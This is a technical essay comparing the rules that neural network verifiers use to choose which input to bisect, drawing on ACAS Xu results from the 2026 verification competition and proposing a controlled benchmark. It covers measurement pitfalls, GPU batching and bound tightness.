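α,β-CROWN won the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition. Its published settings for ACAS Xu start with the longest-edge rule and appear to use a coefficient score only if the proof drags on. Three tools solved every ACAS Xu instance in that competition, so the number of solved instances no longer helps to compare their rules.

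### Which rule each tool uses

In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe the two most common rules for choosing which input to bisect in α,β-CROWN. "Naive branching" is the longest-edge rule. "Smart branching" uses the lower linear bound a·x + c and bisects the input with the highest |a_i|·w_i, where w_i is the width of the box in input i. They often prefer smart branching but note that it does not always help.

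Smart branching has the same name as the lookahead rule of Bunel and colleagues, but it does not compute bounds for the two halves of each possible cut. It is closer to ReCIPH, except that it uses only the coefficients of the lower bound, while ReCIPH averages those of the lower and upper bounds. This matters when the two coefficients cancel, as in the function f = 0.5 + 0.1 y + 4 ReLU(x) − x, on which ReCIPH never finishes. The lower coefficient of x is −1, so smart branching cuts x first and needs 3 nodes. In the three-input example, with 0 as the lower line of the ReLU, its scores equal the smear scores, and it also needs 7 nodes.

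MathWorks reproduces the ACAS Xu settings that the α,β-CROWN team published for the 2023 competition. The main branching method is "naive", the bounds come from CROWN, and the program processes boxes in batches of 1,000. A second group of "enhanced" options, with a "patience" of 20, specifies smart branching and α-CROWN, a slower version of CROWN that tightens the bounds by adjusting the slopes of the lower bounding lines. Judging by the names, the verifier cuts the longest edge for 20 rounds, then switches to the enhanced methods for the unresolved boxes.

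Many ACAS Xu proofs would then finish before the switch. If each round bisects every box in a batch once, 20 rounds cover about 11,000 boxes. The longest-edge rule needed only about 1,500 boxes per φ1 network in Durand's experiments, which used equivalent bounds.

The settings also include a coefficient threshold of 0.01 for smart branching. If the program raises smaller coefficients to this value, every input with a nonzero interval width keeps a positive score. Cutting an input shrinks its score, so the verifier would eventually cut every input.

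These settings may be out of date. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak et al., 2024) reports that the α,β-CROWN team improved its input-splitting algorithms that year. The newest competition report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), does not state which rule the winning entry used to choose the input dimension to split.

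In the report, PyRAT's developers name ReCIPH as an example of the rules it uses to split inputs on small networks. On larger ReLU networks, PyRAT splits neurons. CORA, the verifier of Koller and colleagues, splits inputs and neurons at the same time. CORA's entry may use Koller and colleagues' score based on the size of the output zonotope, but the entry's description doesn't mention it.

The descriptions of the other leading tools don't include a rule for choosing which input dimension to bisect. NeuralSAT works like a solver for logical formulas, learning from each combination of neuron states that it rules out. Vibecheck, which came second overall, has its own branch-and-bound solver for GPUs. Bright lets users plug in their own rules.

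### ACAS Xu in the 2026 competition

The benchmark had 186 instances, covering φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks and φ5 to φ10 on one network each. Each instance had a time limit of 116 seconds. The property holds in 139 instances and fails in 47. The table shows six of the stronger tools. Ladner and colleagues measured each tool's start-up time on trivial networks and subtracted it from the running times.

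| Tool | Rule for choosing an input | Solved (of 186) | Typical time or range for φ1 proofs (seconds) | Start-up (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Longest edge, then smart branching (2023 settings) | 186 | About 2 | 5.6 |
| PyRAT | ReCIPH or similar | 186 | 1.1 to 2.8 | 7.5 |
| Vibecheck | Not stated | 186 | 3.3 to 5.4 | 1.7 |
| CORA | Not stated | 184 | 2.1 to 7.8 | 1.0 |
| NeuralSAT | Not stated | 183 | 11 to 31 | 3.2 |
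| Bright | Not stated | 179 | 11 to 21 | 2.9 |

PyRAT proved φ1 on all 45 networks in a little over a minute in total. In 2017, Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove it on 41 of them.

We can learn little about input selection from the few instances that the top-ranked tools still fail to solve. NeuralSAT's three unsolved instances all have counterexamples, so it missed no proofs. CORA missed two proofs, one of φ2 and one of φ6. The φ2 proof was hard for the leading tools too, taking them 13 to 18 seconds. On another φ2 proof, α,β-CROWN took 3.9 seconds, Vibecheck 8.1 and PyRAT 25.4. Different input splits may have contributed to that gap, but the tools also differ in their bounds and GPU use.

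Running times on the easier instances are even less informative. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT take longer to start than to prove φ1 on a typical network. NeuralSAT took 11 to 12 seconds even on proofs that α,β-CROWN completed in 0.3 seconds, which suggests a fixed delay rather than a large search tree.

The leading verifiers do differ on a new benchmark, isomorphic ACAS Xu. Of its 50 instances, α,β-CROWN solved all 50, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. Ladner and colleagues do not describe the benchmark yet, and the results cannot show whether input selection caused the differences. PyRAT, for instance, proved more instances than Vibecheck but found none of the four counterexamples, while Vibecheck found all four. Another new benchmark, monotonic ACAS Xu, cannot be used to compare proofs because all 50 of its properties are false.

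### What tighter bounds leave for the rule to do

A lower line of slope one half proves the three-input property without any cut, but other slopes work too. As Li and colleagues explain, the lower line of an unstable ReLU can have any slope α from 0 to 1. The lower bound on f is then 3.8 + 0.1 x1 + 3 x2 + (2α − 1) x3, and its minimum on the original box is

0.5 − 0.9·|2α − 1|.

This bound rises by 1.8 per unit of α, from −0.4 at α = 0 to its maximum of 0.5 at α = ½. At α = 0, the proof takes 3 nodes or 19, depending on which input the verifier cuts. Any α between about 0.23 and 0.77 gives a positive bound, so the verifier makes no cut. α-CROWN can find such a slope by taking gradient steps from α = 0.

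SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal competition entry, provides a similar test on real networks. It searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, and never splits anything. It proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu instances: 25 of the 42 for φ3 and 29 of the 42 for φ4. For these 54, it doesn't matter which input the verifier would bisect if it starts with α-CROWN.

Fourteen of SuperSimple's proofs took about 6.5 seconds each, and the other 40 took about 9.6. The faster ones probably needed only CROWN. If so, adjusting the slopes almost quadrupled the number of properties that need no cut.

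Agate, another entry, combined interval arithmetic with input splitting on a GPU. It completed 85 proofs, including nearly all those for φ3 and φ4, but proved φ1 on only 3 of the 45 networks. On the easier properties, many splits can therefore make up for the very loose bounds of interval arithmetic, but Agate ran out of time on most of the harder ones.

The rule still matters in some cases even with tighter bounds. SuperSimple proved φ1 on none of the 45 networks, so all of those proofs still need input splits even with α-CROWN. But α-CROWN takes extra time on every box to adjust the slopes, so the α,β-CROWN settings start with CROWN and use α-CROWN only on boxes still unproved after the first rounds.

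A change in the bounds also changes any score computed from them. In the example, the lower coefficient of x3 is −1 when α = 0 but 0 when α = ½. A coefficient-based rule can therefore rank the inputs differently when the slopes change, even though the network and the box stay the same.

### Why measurements of a rule can disagree

Node count is the most direct measure of a splitting rule, but studies count different things. Some count every box the verifier bounds, and others count only the boxes it accepts. The first count is almost twice the second, which can distort comparisons between studies. A node count also understates the work lookahead requires if it leaves out the trial halves that the verifier bounds and then discards.

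Running time includes the work on those halves, but it also depends on the program and the machine. For example, DCut's slanted cuts usually produced fewer subproblems than ReluVal's cuts but took longer. Average depth is a poor measure for uneven trees such as ReluVal's.

Time limits also distort comparisons because they hide the size of the largest trees. Suppose rule A takes 5 seconds on each of nine problems and 50 seconds on a tenth. Rule B takes 2 seconds on each of the nine but would take 5,000 on the tenth. With a 60-second limit, B averages 2 seconds on the problems it solves, while A averages 9.5. Counting B's timeout as 60 seconds raises its average to only 7.8, so B still looks faster. Without a limit, A would need 95 seconds for all ten problems and B would need 5,018.

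In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a splitting rule for Marabou and tested it on ACAS Xu. The rule chooses which neuron to split and which of its two cases to explore first, not which input to bisect. On φ1 to φ4, it averaged 693 seconds per query, compared with 771 for the fastest standard rule, although it needed about 5% more solver iterations. Both averages count a timeout as one hour. The standard rule timed out on four more of the 170 queries, which adds 85 seconds to its average, more than the whole difference between the two rules. Solving four more queries is a real improvement, but the size of the reported saving depends heavily on the one-hour limit.

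### Counterexamples and luck

False properties mostly test how well a tool searches for counterexamples. Of the 47 false ACAS Xu instances in the 2026 competition, 39 concern φ2. SobolBox, a tool that samples inputs and then improves the most promising ones, found counterexamples for 42 of the 47 without computing bounds on any box. α,β-CROWN solved almost all of them in under half a second each. It took 0.37 seconds on φ7, which had taken ReluVal about two and a half hours.

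If a comparison includes these instances, a verifier can therefore score well because of a good attack (a direct search for violating inputs) rather than a good choice of cuts. Li and colleagues describe a typical setup in which α,β-CROWN runs an attack before it splits anything and searches again within the smaller boxes. A verifier can also find a counterexample early by luck, which distorts the comparison further.

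A property counted as "verified" may not have been proved. SobolBox reports that a property holds if the output ranges it found by sampling contain no violation, but the sampling may have missed the worst input. The competition still credited SobolBox with 115 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties, because it penalizes such an answer only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

### What a GPU changes

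On a single processor core, verification time grows roughly with the number of boxes the verifier bounds. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes together on a GPU. Suppose a GPU can bound up to 1,000 boxes in one pass, and each pass takes the same time regardless of how many boxes it includes.

With 20 open boxes and five inputs, an ordinary rule needs bounds for 40 halves, and lookahead needs bounds for 200. Both fit in one pass, so lookahead takes almost no extra time. With 1,000 open boxes, the ordinary rule needs 2,000 bounds, or two passes, while lookahead needs 10,000, or ten passes, which makes each round about five times slower. This favours using lookahead only for the first few rounds, when few boxes are open.

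Davis and colleagues tested their neuron lookahead in Marabou on networks from computer systems. Changing the lookahead's depth and number of candidates made little difference, except that setting both to 10 added enough work to make Marabou perform worse.

On a GPU, a smaller tree may also not run any faster. If each level fits in one pass, a tree with 900 boxes per level takes no longer than an equally deep tree with 90. Depth then predicts running time better than node count does. Node count matters again once the levels no longer fit.

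### The main studies side by side

The studies of selection rules differ in almost every choice that affects the result.

| Study | Rule tested | Bounds | Baseline | Main measures | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Smear score | Linear expressions with a constant lower line | Fixed order | Depth, time | – |
| Rubies-Royo and colleagues | Shadow prices | Linear programs | Smear score over all outputs | Nodes, depth, time | 3 hours |
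| Bunel and colleagues | Lookahead | Linear programs | Longest edge | Properties settled, nodes | 2 hours |
| Kern and colleagues | Coefficients at unstable neurons | Linear expressions with fresh variables | Probably longest edge | Instances settled, time | 60 seconds |
| Durand | ReCIPH | DeepPoly and zonotopes | Longest edge, smear score | Boxes | – |
| Boetius and colleagues | Lookahead | CROWN | Longest edge | Problems solved | 15 minutes |
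| Koller and colleagues | Growth of the output zonotope | Zonotopes | Gradient at the centre | Subproblems | – |
| Hjort and Rezine | Slanted cuts | Neurify's relaxation | ReluVal | Subproblems, depth, time | – |

The improvement factors from different rows can't be compared directly or multiplied. A tenfold improvement over bisecting the longest edge with linear programs does not imply a tenfold improvement with CROWN, because the tighter bounds leave different boxes open. The studies by Durand and by Boetius and colleagues have the most similar setups, with equivalent bounds and the same baseline, but one used mainly ACAS Xu and the other used fairness problems.

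Lookahead, ReCIPH and the two scores based on unstable neurons have each beaten some baseline, but no study in the table compares all four in the same program.

### A controlled comparison

ACAS Xu can still fill that gap because the rules can produce very different trees even when every tool finishes in time. A reader whose verifier bisects inputs could run the comparison as follows.

1. Use only the 139 true instances, with the competition's scaled inputs. Switch off the counterexample search, clipping and the monotonicity shortcut for every rule.
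2. Bound each original box once and discard the instances that this already proves. With bounds as tight as SuperSimple's, 85 remain: 45 for φ1, 6 for φ2, 17 for φ3, 13 for φ4, and one each for φ5, φ6, φ9 and φ10.
3. Run every rule with the same bounding method and break ties in the same way. The rules should include the longest edge, the smear score with magnitudes, ReCIPH, smart branching, a score based on unstable neurons, and lookahead. Random order, run with several seeds, gives a useful lower standard.
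4. Stop each run after a fixed number of bounds instead of a fixed time, and count lookahead's trial halves towards the limit. Record the nodes, the total number of bounds and the maximum depth.
5. Repeat everything with a looser and a tighter relaxation.
6. Measure time separately, once on a single processor core and once on a GPU with a fixed batch size.

A limit of 200,000 bounds would be practical. At about 8 milliseconds per box, roughly PyRAT's speed in Durand's tests, a run that reaches the limit would take about 27 minutes. The limit also exceeds the 142,637 boxes that the longest-edge rule needed on φ5.

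Results should be given as a ratio for each instance, such as the number of bounds computed with lookahead divided by the number computed with the longest edge. The median ratio shows the typical saving, and the total shows whether a few hard instances dominate. If one of the two runs reaches the limit, the ratio is only an upper or lower bound on the true value and should be marked as such. The 45 networks share an architecture and approximate parts of the same system, so 45 similar results on φ1 are weaker evidence than 45 results on unrelated networks.

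Step 5 would measure how much a rule's value depends on the bounds. If lookahead saves a factor of ten with loose bounds but only 20% with tight ones, a developer would do better to improve the bounds first. The experiment could also include the untested score w_i·|a_i − b_i|.

The tool ReluSplitter could make the test harder without changing the property. It rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the function stays the same, and another competition benchmark built with it already includes networks derived from ACAS Xu. The longest-edge rule would still choose the same coordinate for any given box, but scores based on relaxations or unstable neurons could change. Comparing the two networks would show how much those scores depend on how a network is written.

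Testing on other benchmarks with few inputs would show whether the result holds beyond ACAS Xu. LSNC-ReLU, which concerns the stability of a controller for a small aircraft, has six inputs and 80 instances. In the 2026 results, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80, but no other tool proved any of the 68 instances in which the property holds.
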